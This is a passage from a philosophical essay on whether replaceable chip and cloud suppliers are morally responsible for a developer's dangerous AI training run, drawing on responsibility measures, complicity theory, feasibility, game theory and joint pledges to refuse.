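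When all four firms supply, no single refusal would stop the run, so nobody scores 1. But each firm would become pivotal if one other firm refused. D becomes pivotal only if A refuses, while A becomes pivotal if any other firm refuses. So *k* is 1 for every firm, and each scores 1/2. The scores add up to 2, so they are not shares of a whole.

This seems too generous to A, which has two and a half times D's capacity and many more ways of becoming pivotal. The Banzhaf count, which political scientists use to measure voting power, captures the second difference. A firm's count is the number of groups of firms that could carry out the run with it but not without it.

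| Firms that supply | Total (MW) | Firms the run can't lose |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 450 | A, B |
| A, C | 400 | A, C |
| A, B, C | 600 | A |
| A, B, D | 550 | A, B |
| A, C, D | 500 | A, C |
| B, C, D | 450 | B, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 700 | None |

A appears five times in the last column, B and C three times each, and D once. So D has a twelfth of the total power, although it has a seventh of the megawatts.

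The Banzhaf count depends only on the firms' positions, so D gets the same score whether it supplied or refused. It also gives every combination of rivals equal weight, which assumes that each rival independently has a 50% chance of refusing to supply. Few cloud operators are that likely to turn down a large contract. The degree of responsibility depends on what happened, but it doesn't account for size, for the number of ways in which a firm could have become pivotal, or for how likely any of them was. If a fifth firm, E, also supplies 250 megawatts, D's degree of responsibility falls only from 1/2 to 1/3, whereas in the earlier calculation E's arrival cut D's chance of being pivotal by nine-tenths.

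Halpern calls the definition "naive" and considers several repairs. One, which Chockler and Halpern had already proposed, gives each agent a weight. An agent's score is its own weight divided by the sum of that weight and the smallest combined weight of other agents that would have to change to make it pivotal. With megawatts as weights, A scores 5/7, B 4/7, C 3/7 and D 2/7. These scores are proportional to the firms' capacities, so in this case the repair amounts to counting megawatts, which Parfit gave good reason to distrust.

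Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of blame*, which is an agent's expected degree of responsibility, given its beliefs when it acts. Suppose D thinks there is an 80% chance that all its rivals will supply and a 20% chance that A alone has pulled out. D's degree of blame for the run is 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, although it has only a 20% chance of being pivotal. A court or a critic might instead use the beliefs D should have had after making inquiries.

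These numbers don't measure how wrong it was to supply. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives an agent had, and suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. But the numbers do show that "D made no difference" and "D had no part in it" are separate claims. Theories of complicity address whether having a part in the run is wrong.

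### Gardner's answer to the arms dealer

A supplier can be complicit only if the developer does something wrong. If a dangerous run ends without a catastrophe, the developer can only have done wrong by exposing other people to the risk. So anyone who accuses the supplier of complicity has to hold that starting the run was wrong regardless of the outcome. That is plausible if the developer ignored a serious danger, but less clear if the developer took every reasonable precaution and some risk remained. In the latter case, the supplier may have no wrongdoing to be complicit in.

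Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that a principal, who commits the wrong, and an accomplice differ in how they cause it. An accomplice causes it through the principal. A person who hires a hitman causes a death, but only the hitman is the killer. Gardner thinks no one can be complicit in a wrong without causally contributing to it. He therefore rejects the rule that Glover drew from Solzhenitsyn, arguing that evil doesn't come into the world unless principals and accomplices bring it there.

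This makes the replacement excuse seem like a problem for Gardner, who discusses it as the arms dealer's defence. If the dealer sells a shipment that a competitor would otherwise have sold, the total number of shipments stays the same. Gardner replies that the dealer has added one deal and subtracted another, and may not treat them as cancelling out. He is responsible for his own deals in a way that he isn't for his competitors'. He can cite the deal he prevented to justify the one he made, but only if he made it *in order to* prevent the other. Arms dealers who use the defence are obviously not in business to reduce arms dealing by others, so they can't justify their deals this way.

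This leaves room for the worse-actor argument but narrows it a great deal. A cloud operator can use the argument if it took the contract to keep out a careless rival, but not if it took the contract for the money and thought of the rival only afterwards. A company's reasons are hard to establish, but if it would have taken the work even had the likely replacement been just as careful, the rival's carelessness wasn't its reason.

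Gardner's argument that the seller needs a justification assumes only that the seller really helped. This is his answer to the possible objection that he has assumed selling is wrong. The seller should have the chance to justify its help before we decide whether it counts as an accomplice.

That reply seems fair, but D might concede that it has something to justify, and then say that it needed the revenue and that nobody is worse off. Gardner's argument rules out defending the sale as a way of preventing someone else's. It gives much less guidance on how good a reason D needs when its sale left everyone as safe as they would otherwise have been. It therefore supports a pro tanto duty of unknown weight.

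### Taking part, and degrees of complicity

Christopher Kutz's book *Complicity* (2000) holds people responsible for what they take part in, even if their participation makes no difference. As Katz sets out the view, people act jointly if they have overlapping ideas of a shared goal and each voluntarily does something meant to contribute to it. Kutz's example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. An airman shares responsibility for the destruction even if the raid would have been just as destructive without him. He has still taken part if he opposes the raid and flies only because he fears a dishonourable discharge.

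Kutz's account can handle redundancy, because an airman's purpose doesn't depend on how many other aircraft are flying. But many suppliers have no such purpose. Katz makes this point about a shopper who buys a dress made by slaves. She wants a dress, and isn't trying to help the shop source or sell its goods. She isn't acting jointly with the other customers either, since she probably never thinks about them. Katz concludes that the shopper is complicit because she knowingly makes a causal contribution, and that joining in is something further and perhaps worse. Similarly, rival cloud operators may all supply the same training run without having a joint project.

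Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), object to using "complicity" for so many kinds of involvement, because conspiring with a wrongdoer is much worse than turning a blind eye. They grade a contribution by how central it is to the wrong, what the contributor knew, and how far the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose. In Katz's summary, the minimum for responsibility is a voluntary act that contributes causally to the wrong, by someone who knew or should have known both that it was a wrong and that the act would contribute to it. Such an act is wrong pro tanto but may still be right all things considered.

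Lepora and Goodin also account for redundancy. They call an act *essential* if the wrong couldn't have happened without it in any realistic version of events, and *potentially essential* if that is true in only some versions. D's supply is potentially essential, because A might have refused. They calculate how bad a contribution is by multiplying the badness of the wrong by the size of the contribution. The size shrinks as more people contribute and as more chance events and other people's choices come between the contribution and the wrong.

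The result depends heavily on how one measures D's contribution. If the run's expected harm is $3 billion, D's share is $1.5 billion by its degree of responsibility, about $430 million by its seventh of the megawatts, and $250 million by its twelfth of the Banzhaf count. All three exceed the $50 million that D would earn. But these figures assign D a share of moral responsibility, and don't measure harm that D could prevent. A consequentialist would ask why D should give up $50 million to avoid that responsibility when everyone would remain in exactly the same danger.

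### Caring too little

One answer is that blame doesn't depend only on effects. In *You Just Didn't Care Enough*, published in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2023), Mattias Gunnemyr and Caroline Torpe Touborg argue that people are to blame for a bad outcome if it happened because they cared less than morality requires. Their account of "because" requires that a chain of events connect the lack of care to the outcome, and that the lack of care made the outcome more *secure*, meaning that more would have had to be different for it not to happen.

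The requirement of a connecting chain means that a rival who was only waiting to act isn't to blame. Suppose Suzy breaks a window with a stone, and Billy, who would have thrown one a moment later, walks away satisfied. Suzy is to blame for the broken window, but Billy isn't, because no chain of events leads from him to the glass. His readiness doesn't excuse Suzy. With Billy ready to throw, the window would have survived only if both of them had cared more about it, whereas if Suzy had cared enough, only Billy would have had to change.

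D's supply makes the run more secure in the same way. When all four firms supply, the run stops only if at least two refuse. Without D, a refusal by A would be enough to stop it. D's 100 megawatts therefore protect the developer in case A changes its mind. The developer would probably value that protection even if it never needed it.

Gunnemyr and Touborg apply their account to three boat owners, Ann, Beth and Claire, who all use a cheap paint that is poisoning a lake. The lake dies, and would have survived only if at least two of them had switched to a safer paint. Ann says her not caring made no difference because the other two didn't care either. The first reply is that Beth and Claire can say the same, and if all three defences succeed, nobody's indifference killed the lake, although together their indifference plainly did. The second reply is that the defences are inconsistent, because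 Ann treats her own attitude as changeable and Beth's as fixed, while Beth does the reverse. Blame must be judged from a point of view that everyone involved could accept, and from there all three could have cared.

This may be the most direct reply to a group of redundant suppliers who each point at the others. But it faces a problem once we include the developer, who could call off the run alone. Whether or not D supplies, the run would stop if the developer changed its mind, so if we simply count how many parties would have to change their minds to stop the run, D's supply doesn't make it any more secure. To get the intended result, we have to hold the developer's determination fixed while letting the suppliers' attitudes vary. Gunnemyr and Touborg allow a similar step when they suggest that someone judging the paint manufacturer could treat the boat owners' indifference as background.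 D will ask why it may not then treat A's willingness as background too. The best answer is probably that A and D are in the same position and each would excuse itself by pointing to the other, while the developer can't say that somebody else would have decided to start its run.

The account also implies that people aren't to blame for an outcome nobody could have prevented. In one example, Suzy flips a switch that sends a runaway trolley down another track, hoping to kill five people, but the two tracks rejoin before they reach the five. She is to blame for trying, but not for the deaths, because the five would have died whatever she or anyone else had cared about. A supplier would have a comparable defence if nobody could stop the training run. Having willing competitors doesn't give it that defence, because they could refuse too.

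### Three kinds of supplier

On these accounts, a supplier's responsibility depends on its relationship to the developer. A chip company might sell standard processors to a distributor, which sells them to a data-centre operator, which rents them to the developer. Kutz would probably not count the company as a participant, since its goal is to sell chips and it may never have heard of the training run. Lepora and Goodin would rate its contribution low, because it knew little and other firms made choices in between. For Gunnemyr and Touborg, much depends on whether a company that cared enough would have asked where its chips were going.

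The company can't avoid the question just by saying it never intended its chips for a dangerous run. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that people who build civilian AI systems bear some responsibility for reasonably foreseeable military uses, including uses they didn't want. Because this responsibility depends on what they could have foreseen, they can't escape it by refusing to think about those uses. Developers can reduce their responsibility by testing what their systems can do, marking them so that others can trace them, and monitoring how people use them.

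Applying this to chips takes some care, because a chip company can easily foresee that some of its processors will train frontier models but may be unable to foresee which buyer will train one recklessly. If the first kind of foresight were enough for serious blame, the company could hardly sell to anybody. It seems more reasonable to expect the company to check large buyers, and to blame it for a particular training run only if it found warning signs or would have found them by checking.

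Suppose an engineering firm designs a cluster of machines for one specific run. Its staff spend a year with the developer, fitting the network to the planned model, and stay on call during training. They know what the machines are for, and they do the work so that the training will succeed. All of these accounts treat the firm as complicit if the run is wrong and the firm had good reason to know that. The firm's knowledge and aims are the same even if another contractor was ready to build the same cluster. The engineers' private hope that the developer will cancel is no excuse either, just as such a hope doesn't excuse the reluctant airman.

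A cloud firm that owns a seventh of the developer is harder to classify. Renting out capacity is a contribution like any other supplier's. If the firm bought newly issued shares, its money may also have paid for the run, but if it bought them from an earlier investor, the developer received none of it. The firm's stake in the developer's success is some evidence of a shared purpose, though an investor may care only about the share price, not this particular run. What the firm may know matters more. A large investor often hears about plans that an ordinary landlord doesn't, and once it has good reason to believe that the next run is dangerous, it can't claim to be as ignorant as the chip company.

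So equally replaceable suppliers can differ greatly in how involved they are. If two firms each rent out 100 megawatts that other suppliers could provide, one may still be much more complicit than the other.

### Whether a small contribution makes only a weak duty

The most damaging objection is that even though redundant contributors are complicit, their complicity may not matter much. Katz raises it against his own view. Suppose a chain store would stop stocking slave-made dresses if fewer than 10,000 people bought them, and a million people do. One more customer, Carla, contributes to slavery, but so slightly that an enormous wrong multiplied by her contribution may still be tiny. Similarly, lighting a gas oven to cook dinner creates a very small risk of killing somebody, but few people think it wrong.

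Katz then varies the price of the alternative. If an equally nice dress made by well-treated workers costs the same, the buyer should choose it, because even a very weak reason is enough when there is no reason against it. If it costs three times as much, and she has a low income and is shopping for her daughter's first day at school, buying the slave-made dress may be permissible. If she could comfortably afford the better dress, Katz leans towards saying she should buy it, but admits that the buyer's own happiness and projects also count, since a duty to make sacrifices to avoid every tiny contribution would soon take over her life.

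Budolfson raises another version of the objection in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*. Oil companies commit serious abuses, and almost everything in a shop has travelled by lorry, using their fuel. If any link to wrongdoing created a strong reason not to buy, people could buy almost nothing. Budolfson infers that mere complicity gives only weak reasons, and that these reasons get stronger the more *essential* harm is to the product. He imagines a skin cream whose manufacturer kills one innocent person for every 100,000 bottles. Another cream involves just as much harm in total, but only because of abuses by its suppliers and by oil companies. Even if one purchase makes no difference in either case, he thinks it is worse to buy the first cream, because nobody could make it without killing, while better regulation could remove the harm from making the second.

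Under Budolfson's test, the strength of a supplier's reason to refuse AI training depends on how the deal is described. Danger isn't essential to renting out computers, or even to training a large model, if the developer could make the run safe by taking longer, so under those descriptions the supplier has only a weak reason to refuse. The reason is stronger if the deal is described as hosting a particular run that the developer has already decided to carry out without taking that time, because the danger is then part of what the supplier has agreed to support. A firm with good reason to believe that the run is dangerous can't honestly describe the deal as just renting out machines.

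Katz gives several reasons why even a small contribution can be wrong. People damage their own integrity when they contribute to something they consider terrible, and those who get used to being complicit in small ways may slide into larger complicity. They also show disregard for the victims. In his example, a man sells a knife to a customer who is evidently about to go on a stabbing spree. The seller might later tell a victim that he had cared deeply about her safety, but he sold the knife anyway. Katz thinks a tiny contribution can show the same disregard, even if nobody finds out about it.

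Some of these replies apply to companies better than others. It isn't obvious that a chip company has integrity to lose, although its engineers do. An organisation can develop a habit of ignoring small wrongs. The point about disregard applies best, because a company's decisions can show how much weight it gives to outsiders' safety. But Katz treats this kind of disrespect as an offence rather than a clear wrong, and accepts that Carla might do better to buy the cheap dress and give the savings to an effective charity. For very small contributors, his replies add something to the duty but don't make it strong.

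Whether this excuses a supplier depends on its size. A publisher whose archive is one of thousands in the training data is in much the same position as Carla, but D is one of four firms, provides a seventh of the megawatts, and would become pivotal if A refused. The objection from tiny contributions therefore does little to excuse a firm like D, although what it would lose by refusing may still excuse it.

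That cost depends partly on the market. If computing power is scarce, D can turn the developer down and rent the same machines to a hospital for about the same price. D is then like Carla with two equally priced dresses, and even a weak duty requires it to refuse. If rivals have plenty of idle machines, D may find no other customer and lose the whole $50 million. Rivals' idle machines are also what make D replaceable, so refusing tends to be more expensive for a replaceable supplier.

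## What suppliers owe when only a joint refusal would work

A replaceable supplier that refuses alone may lose a great deal and achieve nothing. But two suppliers could stop the training run by refusing together, so a firm like D may have a duty other than to refuse alone.

### Which firms could stop the run together

The hypothetical training run needs 400 megawatts, and the four suppliers can offer 700 in total, so a group of them would have to withhold more than 300 to stop it.

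| Pair that refuses | Withheld (MW) | Left for the run (MW) | Does the run stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 450 | 250 | Yes |
| A and C | 400 | 300 | Yes |
| A and D | 350 | 350 | Yes |
| B and C | 350 | 350 | Yes |
| B and D | 300 | 400 | No |
| C and D | 250 | 450 | No |

Spare capacity makes a joint refusal harder. If the fifth supplier, E, offers another 250 megawatts, a group has to withhold more than 550 megawatts, and no two firms have that much between them. Some groups of three do, such as A, B and C with 600 megawatts, but others are too small, such as A, C and D with 500.

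A duty to stop the run is hard to assign to a pair such as B and C. Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What 'We'?*, calls it a mistake to attribute obligations to groups whose members don't coordinate. B and C each have a board that can make decisions, but nobody decides for both. B also belongs to two of the pairs that could stop the run, and giving the duty to only one of those pairs would be arbitrary.

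Pinkert (2015), in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, considers the view that two people can act wrongly together even if neither acts wrongly individually. He objects that if the pair's wrongdoing counts against each member, it also counts against a member who was ready to do her part when her partner wasn't. So each firm probably has its own duty, even if it is a duty to help with something that no firm can do alone.

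### What a group of suppliers is able to do

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, say roughly that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. They propose two tests, both of which Stemplowska (2016) quotes in *Feasibility*. The first is a yes-or-no test, under which an outcome is infeasible for an agent if bringing it about conflicts with a hard constraint, one that nobody could overcome. Under the second, an outcome is more feasible the more likely the agent is to achieve it *if the agent tries*, given softer constraints that people can change.

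Because of the words "if the agent tries", an act can be feasible even when it is very unlikely. The philosopher David Estlund gives the example of a professor who would never dance like a chicken in front of an audience. The chance of the dance is close to zero, but it is feasible because anyone who tried would succeed.

Some philosophers also count an outcome as infeasible if achieving it would be too burdensome. Southwood objects in *The feasibility issue* that whether something is feasible and whether it is very burdensome seem to be different questions. Here, though, "feasible" includes the condition that the agent can bear the burden, so when a supplier calls refusal infeasible, it helps to ask which condition it thinks is unmet. Going bankrupt and missing a sales target are very different reasons for calling a refusal infeasible.

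The test is harder to apply to groups. Stemplowska imagines that everyone on Earth who is able to touch their own nose must do so next Tuesday. If they all tried, nearly all would succeed, so under the test this is highly feasible. That is absurd, because most of them would never hear about the plan. In another of her examples, two people in separate rooms each have 1,000 numbered buttons and can't communicate. They can save a life only by pressing the same number. They might succeed by luck, but Stemplowska denies that saving the life is feasible for them, because neither knows what to do. She therefore adds a condition that each person must know how to carry out the action, or at least know that their part is needed.

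B and C are much better placed to coordinate than the people with the buttons, because they know who their main rivals are and what refusing involves, and an extra refusal by A or D would not spoil the result. But they may not know that the run is dangerous, how much capacity it needs, or that the other firm is having doubts. Until they find out, a joint refusal may be infeasible simply because nobody knows it is available.

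Feasibility also changes with time. Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, points out that she can't speak Portuguese today but can enrol in a class and so come to speak it later. Similarly, B and C may be unable to refuse together this week but able to in six months, if they spend that time gathering evidence and finding a way to coordinate that competition law allows.

Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, considers whether the German army could have overthrown Hitler. It had the weapons and the training, but a soldier who started to plan a coup would soon have confided in an informant, and the penalty was death. She concludes that the army probably lacked the ability, because its members couldn't do their parts. A cloud operator that asks a rival about refusing together risks a lawsuit or an angry customer, which is a real deterrent but a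 much weaker one.

### Rivals that can't refuse and rivals that won't

Suppose B and C each have an 80% chance of carrying out a refusal if they try, since lenders or shareholders might force either firm to back down. If those risks are independent, a joint attempt has a 64% chance of success. But suppose each firm has only a 10% chance of trying. The chance that both try and succeed is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.64, or 0.64%. An analyst could sensibly offer odds of 150 to 1 against the joint refusal, even though it is feasible.

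So D may be right that "the others will never refuse", but that doesn't show that a joint refusal is infeasible. On Stemplowska's rough test, people are unwilling rather than unable to act if some conceivable incentive would get them to do it, and their unwillingness doesn't make the action infeasible. Most companies are plainly just unwilling. For example, C would probably turn the developer down if a government offered to cover C's losses.

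The prediction still affects what D should do now. Lawford-Smith imagines four furniture removers, Kewa, Tom, Mark and Jonno, who drop a piano on a child and can lift it only if all four help. If Kewa has good reason to believe that the others are about to run away, he has no duty to try to lift his corner, though he should try to persuade them to stay. His belief has to be reasonable, so if the other three are already bending down and waiting for him, he can't excuse himself by stubbornly insisting that they won't lift.

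She also considers a group whose members agree not to help. Each member then has excellent evidence that the others will do nothing, and so has no duty to make a futile attempt, but each is to blame for the agreement. Suppliers could end up in the same position without a secret deal. If all four announced that they would sell to any customer who could pay, each would give the others the evidence they later rely on.

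A firm can't use a prediction about itself in the same way. Lawford-Smith discusses an example from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, in which a procrastinating professor is asked to review a book. It would be best for him to accept and write the review, but if he accepts, he won't write it. Lawford-Smith argues that he should still accept and write it, rather than decline and let someone else do it, because he *can* write it. Similarly, B may take C's decision as given, because B doesn't control C, but B may not argue that refusing now is pointless because it would give in to a better offer later.

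### Two games the suppliers could be playing

Whether B and C refuse together depends partly on what each would gain. Suppose A and D are certain to supply their combined 350 megawatts, so the run stops if B and C both refuse but goes ahead if only one does. B and C would each earn $50 million from the contract, and each would give up $80 million to see the run stopped. The table lists B's gain first, then C's, in millions of dollars.

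| | C refuses | C supplies |
|---|---|---|
| **B refuses** | 80, 80 | 0, 50 |
| **B supplies** | 50, 0 | 50, 50 |

Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. B does better by refusing if C refuses (80 against 50) and by supplying if C supplies (50 against 0). Once both firms refuse or both supply, neither gains by changing course alone. If B thinks C will refuse with probability *p*, refusing is worth 80*p* to B and supplying is worth 50, so B refuses if *p* is above 62.5%.

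The $80 million measures only how much the run's danger matters to B. If B gave full weight to the $3 billion of expected harm from the earlier example, and left the run's benefits aside, refusing would be worth $3,000*p* million, and B should refuse once *p* passed 1/60, or about 1.7%. Much of the apparent need for assurance comes from how little weight a firm gives to harm to others.

The developer can change the suppliers' incentives. Once C has refused, the run can't go ahead without B, so the developer has a strong reason to offer B more than the usual price. Suppose it offers B an extra $60 million, and would offer C the same if B had refused.

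| | C refuses | C supplies |
|---|---|---|
| **B refuses** | 80, 80 | 0, 110 |
| **B supplies** | 110, 0 | 50, 50 |

B now does better by supplying, whether C refuses (110 instead of 80) or supplies (50 instead of 0). The same is true of C, so both supply and get 50, although both would have got 80 by refusing. Any bonus above $30 million creates this *prisoner's dilemma*. A deposit can undo it if a firm forfeits $40 million by supplying after its partner has refused. It would then get 70 instead of 110, which is less than the 80 it gets by refusing, so the firms are back in an assurance game.

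The dilemma explains why a joint refusal might collapse, but it is a poor excuse for the firm that abandons the refusal. B can earn the bonus only because C's refusal has made B's choice decisive, so B can no longer claim that someone else would supply if B refused.

Suppliers also have less reason to free-ride than people do in most problems of this kind. Someone who skips a beach clean-up still enjoys the clean beach and has the afternoon free. But if the other suppliers stop the training run, a firm that didn't join them loses the contract anyway, though it may keep the developer's goodwill.

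### How everyone can act for the best and still fail

Pinkert's main example shows that the assurance problem would remain even if nobody were selfish. Ann and Ben own factories on the same river. Each employs 100 people, and a fishing community of 100 lives downstream. The waste from either factory alone would kill all the fish. If only one owner switches to a clean process, that owner can't compete and goes out of business. So 300 people keep their livelihoods if both factories are clean, 200 if both pollute, and 100 if only one is clean.

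If Ben will pollute whatever Ann does, the best thing Ann can do is pollute too, and the same is true for Ben. According to *act consequentialism*, the view that each person should do whatever has the best consequences, neither of them acts wrongly, even though 100 people lose livelihoods that Ann and Ben could easily have saved together.

The philosopher Donald Regan examined cases with this structure in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Pinkert reports that he concluded that no principle that looks only at acts can solve the problem. People who all follow such a principle may still miss the best result they could have reached together. According to Hindriks's *When to Start Saving the Planet?* (2023), an argument in Jackson's *Group Morality* (1987) implies that no individual has a duty to prevent a harm like this.

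Pinkert rejects the simple solution of requiring everyone to do what would be best if everyone did it. Such a rule is reckless, Pinkert argues, because it requires Ann to go clean even when she knows Ben won't, which puts 100 people out of work and saves no fish. It would likewise require a supplier to refuse even when refusing ruins the firm and has no effect on the training run.

Pinkert's own answer is that people ought to act for the best as things stand and also be people who would act for the best if others acted differently. Ann may pollute while Ben does, but she must be ready to stop if he stops. If neither is ready, each has a moral defect, even though neither act was wrong. They don't care enough, or in the right way, about the workers and the fishing community. This view resembles the argument about caring too little, except that Pinkert places the fault in a person's character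 and doesn't need to show that it led to the harm.

He also proves that, with this requirement in place, whenever a group fails to reach the best result open to it, at least one member has failed to meet a moral requirement. The proof assumes that everyone knows the facts and would still know them if others acted differently. Suppose two people, Ann and Ben, fail to reach their best result. At least one of them, say Ann, didn't do her part. If doing it would have led to a better result, she acted wrongly. If it wouldn't have, that can only be because Ben would have failed to do his part, so he wasn't ready to cooperate. For three or more people, one can imagine the first person doing her part and apply the same reasoning to the rest.

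The proof works only if people can respond to one another. If Ann and Ben must choose at the same moment, Ann can't see and react to a change of heart by Ben. On Pinkert's figures, she is then permitted to pollute if she thinks Ben has at most a one in three chance of going clean. (If *p* is that chance, going clean saves 100 + 200*p* livelihoods on average, and polluting saves 200 − 100*p*.) Regan thought people should look for others who are willing to cooperate and then play their part in the best plan for that group. Pinkert replies that this assumes they can talk beforehand, and that if they can, his own requirement will also lead them to agree. Cloud contracts take months to negotiate, so suppliers usually have time to respond.

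### Steps short of refusal

Pinkert applies his view to arms dealers who sell to a rich warlord. If the other dealers offer far more weapons than the warlord wants, one more dealer doesn't act wrongly by offering hers. But she must be willing to stop if enough others would, and Pinkert suggests (without arguing for it) that she must also let them know she is willing. She could sign a contract not to sell if a given number of other dealers sign the same one. More simply, she could stop selling, which would show the others that she is willing to cut the warlord off.

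This approach is more lenient about the sale than the theories of complicity are, but the two can be combined. A supplier with a weak duty to refuse and strong reasons to sell may still have a duty to make a joint refusal easier.

Saying "we would refuse if our rivals did" is a start but not enough, because if B and C both say only this, each can wait for the other and go on supplying forever without breaking its word. Hindriks describes a solution from the philosopher Robert Goodin, in which each party makes two promises, "I will if you will" and "I will if you will if I will". C's first promise meets the condition in B's second, so B has to refuse, and C's first promise then obliges C to refuse too.

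Suppliers could achieve the same thing with a written pledge that takes effect once enough firms have signed. A good trigger would be the point at which the firms that haven't signed can no longer provide the 400 megawatts. If only B and D sign, the others can still provide exactly 400, so the pledge doesn't take effect and neither loses a sale. If A and D sign, it does take effect. Unlike a fixed number of signatures, this trigger would also adjust if E entered the market.

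A firm's pledge is worth little if its contracts prevent the firm from acting on it. Pinkert draws on the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's suggestion that people ought to leave it up to others whether the best joint outcome comes about. A supplier that signs a ten-year contract with no way out makes that outcome impossible, whatever the others do. It could instead reserve the right to suspend service if an outside evaluator finds serious danger or if the pledge takes effect. It could also ask for enough information about the training run to know when either has happened.

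A supplier can warn the authorities without help from its rivals. The philosopher Elizabeth Cripps, whose work on climate change Hindriks discusses, thinks individuals can often achieve more by promoting collective action than by cutting their own emissions. A regulator could impose the same limit on all four suppliers, so none would have to trust the others. But a warning may achieve nothing if the regulator lacks the power to act.

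Finally, suppliers could help create a body that decides for all of them. Stephanie Collins, a philosopher who works on the duties of groups, calls this a duty to *collectivise*. She holds that when people who aren't yet organised could prevent a serious harm together, each should take steps towards forming a group that can. Lawford-Smith sees a difficulty, because forming a group is itself something that several people must do together. Each may therefore need to believe that the others will join in before having a duty to begin, and the same problem arises for every earlier step. This seems less serious for suppliers, because one firm can draft a pledge or ask a regulator to call a meeting without anyone's cooperation.

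### Who should go first

These steps take time, and the developer may be preparing the run meanwhile. Hindriks asks when people who could prevent a harm together must start doing their part rather than recruiting others. He rejects the view that a person has a duty only if she controls the outcome, because then nobody would have a duty in most such cases. He also rejects the view that she must know her contribution will help, because then everyone could wait until enough others had committed.

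In his own view, the *prospect* of success has to be good enough. The act must raise the chance of preventing the harm by enough, the resulting chance must be high enough, the person must have adequate reason to believe both of these things, and she must have no other excuse. How high the chance must be depends on the harm and on how burdensome the act is. Parents who lose a teddy bear in a shopping centre may give up once they are unlikely to find it, but even a small chance of finding a lost child is reason to keep looking.

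In the earlier calculation, where each rival had a 10% chance of refusing, D's refusal raised the chance that the run would fail from 2.8% to 10.9%. If the harm is a catastrophe and D would lose $50 million by refusing, Hindriks's view could well require D to refuse, even though the run would still go ahead about nine times out of ten. It probably would not require this if refusing would bankrupt D, or if E's arrival had made that 8.1-point increase ten times smaller.

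Going first can also be the best way to recruit others. Hindriks imagines a man who arrives at a party in an SUV and urges another guest to stop driving a gas-guzzling car for fun. He explains that he will give it up when enough other people do. His position is consistent, but he persuades nobody. Hindriks concludes that people who want others to act usually have to act themselves, and sometimes straight away. A supplier that gave up even one contract would be more believable than one that only issued statements.

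Hindriks's argument is weaker when the first move risks a heavy loss. A driver who stops driving for fun loses a little pleasure, while a small cloud operator might lose its main customer and get no second chance to refuse. The firm could start by giving dated notice that it will not renew the contract, or by turning down only an expansion. Hindriks also accepts that people who begin when success is still unlikely often do more than duty requires.

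### Taking up the slack

Suppliers might limit a run instead of stopping it, and then they have to decide how much power each will withhold. Suppose the developer would use every megawatt it could get, but the run is safe only at 400 megawatts or less. The four suppliers then have to withhold 300 of their 700 megawatts. If they divide the cut in proportion to capacity, each withholds three-sevenths of its power, or about 43%. If A withholds nothing, the other three have to withhold 300 of their 450 megawatts, or two-thirds each.

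Some philosophers think it unfair to demand more of B, C and D just because A does nothing. In *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, Finley (2023) agrees that the result is unfair but blames A rather than the principle that requires more of the others. In his view, someone who doesn't do their part in a rescue wrongs both the people they fail to rescue and the rescuers who have to do more. He thinks the rescuers must still take up at least some of the slack, but he doesn't try to say how much.

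A remains responsible for withholding its own 43%, even if the other three are willing to make up the difference. Finley argues that A can "expect" them to do so in only one sense of the word. A can *predict* that its rivals will withhold two-thirds of their capacity, but it can *require* only 43% of them. The replacement excuse uses the same ambiguity in the opposite direction, since a supplier predicts that its rivals will do wrong and treats that prediction as if it settled what the supplier itself must do.

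If A and B both sell everything, the developer already has 450 megawatts, and C and D can't keep the run within the safe limit even by withholding all they have. Another of Finley's examples fits their position. A man has been poisoned, and the antidote has two ingredients, each useless without the other. Smith has one and refuses to give it up because he likes its colour. Jones has the other, offers it at once and begs Smith to do the same. Finley holds Smith, but not Jones, responsible for the death. If neither had been willing, both would have been responsible, although neither could have saved the man alone. On this view, C and D may keep selling, but they can't claim to be as innocent as Jones unless they have shown that they were ready to stop.

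### Whether readiness is too cheap to matter

A sceptic could say that this duty is very easy for a supplier to meet. The supplier can declare that it would join a refusal, knowing that its rivals never will, and keep collecting its fees with a clear conscience. Pinkert concedes that Ann's readiness doesn't improve the world if Ben is determined to pollute. A duty that a firm can meet just by issuing a statement may even do harm if it makes the public think that somebody is dealing with the danger.

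The best reply is that one firm's readiness to refuse changes what the other can achieve. Suppose B has promised to pull out if C does, and C knows B will keep that promise. C's refusal would then stop the run, because A and D can't supply it alone. C can no longer say that refusing makes no difference, as it could when B would have supplied regardless. Supplying is now wrong under ordinary act consequentialism. If B and C each make this promise and believe the other's, neither has that excuse.

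This also shows how to recognise an empty promise. C could pledge to refuse once A, B and D have all refused, but by then only C's own 150 megawatts would be left and the run would already be impossible. C could never lose this contract by keeping that pledge, and the pledge could never help anyone. A useful pledge takes effect when the firm's own refusal would stop the run, which for C is as soon as either A or B refuses, and for D is when A does. An outsider who knows the capacities can check whether a pledge meets this condition, whether the firm's contracts let it keep its word, and whether it would forfeit any money by breaking it.

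A firm that makes such a pledge still gives up little if nobody else signs. That seems acceptable for a small firm that has seriously tried to persuade its rivals to join and would be ruined by refusing alone. The lack of other signatories is a much weaker defence for a firm that could quickly rent the same machines to another customer, since it can refuse without its rivals.

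## How replaceable chip and cloud suppliers are

The replacement excuse depends on the other firms having enough capacity to fill the gap if one refuses. Electricity grid operators regularly check whether a region can do without a particular power company, because a company it can't do without can charge very high prices. Their test works for AI suppliers too, but the result depends on whether one applies it to the whole market or a single training run.

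### The residual supply index

CAISO (2020), the operator of California's grid, tests for pivotal suppliers and uses the *residual supply index* to show how close a supplier is to being one. The index is the capacity of all other suppliers divided by demand, and below 1 the supplier left out is pivotal. CAISO (2019) extends the index to groups of firms by leaving out all their capacity at once:

residual supply index = (total supply − supply of the firms left out) / demand

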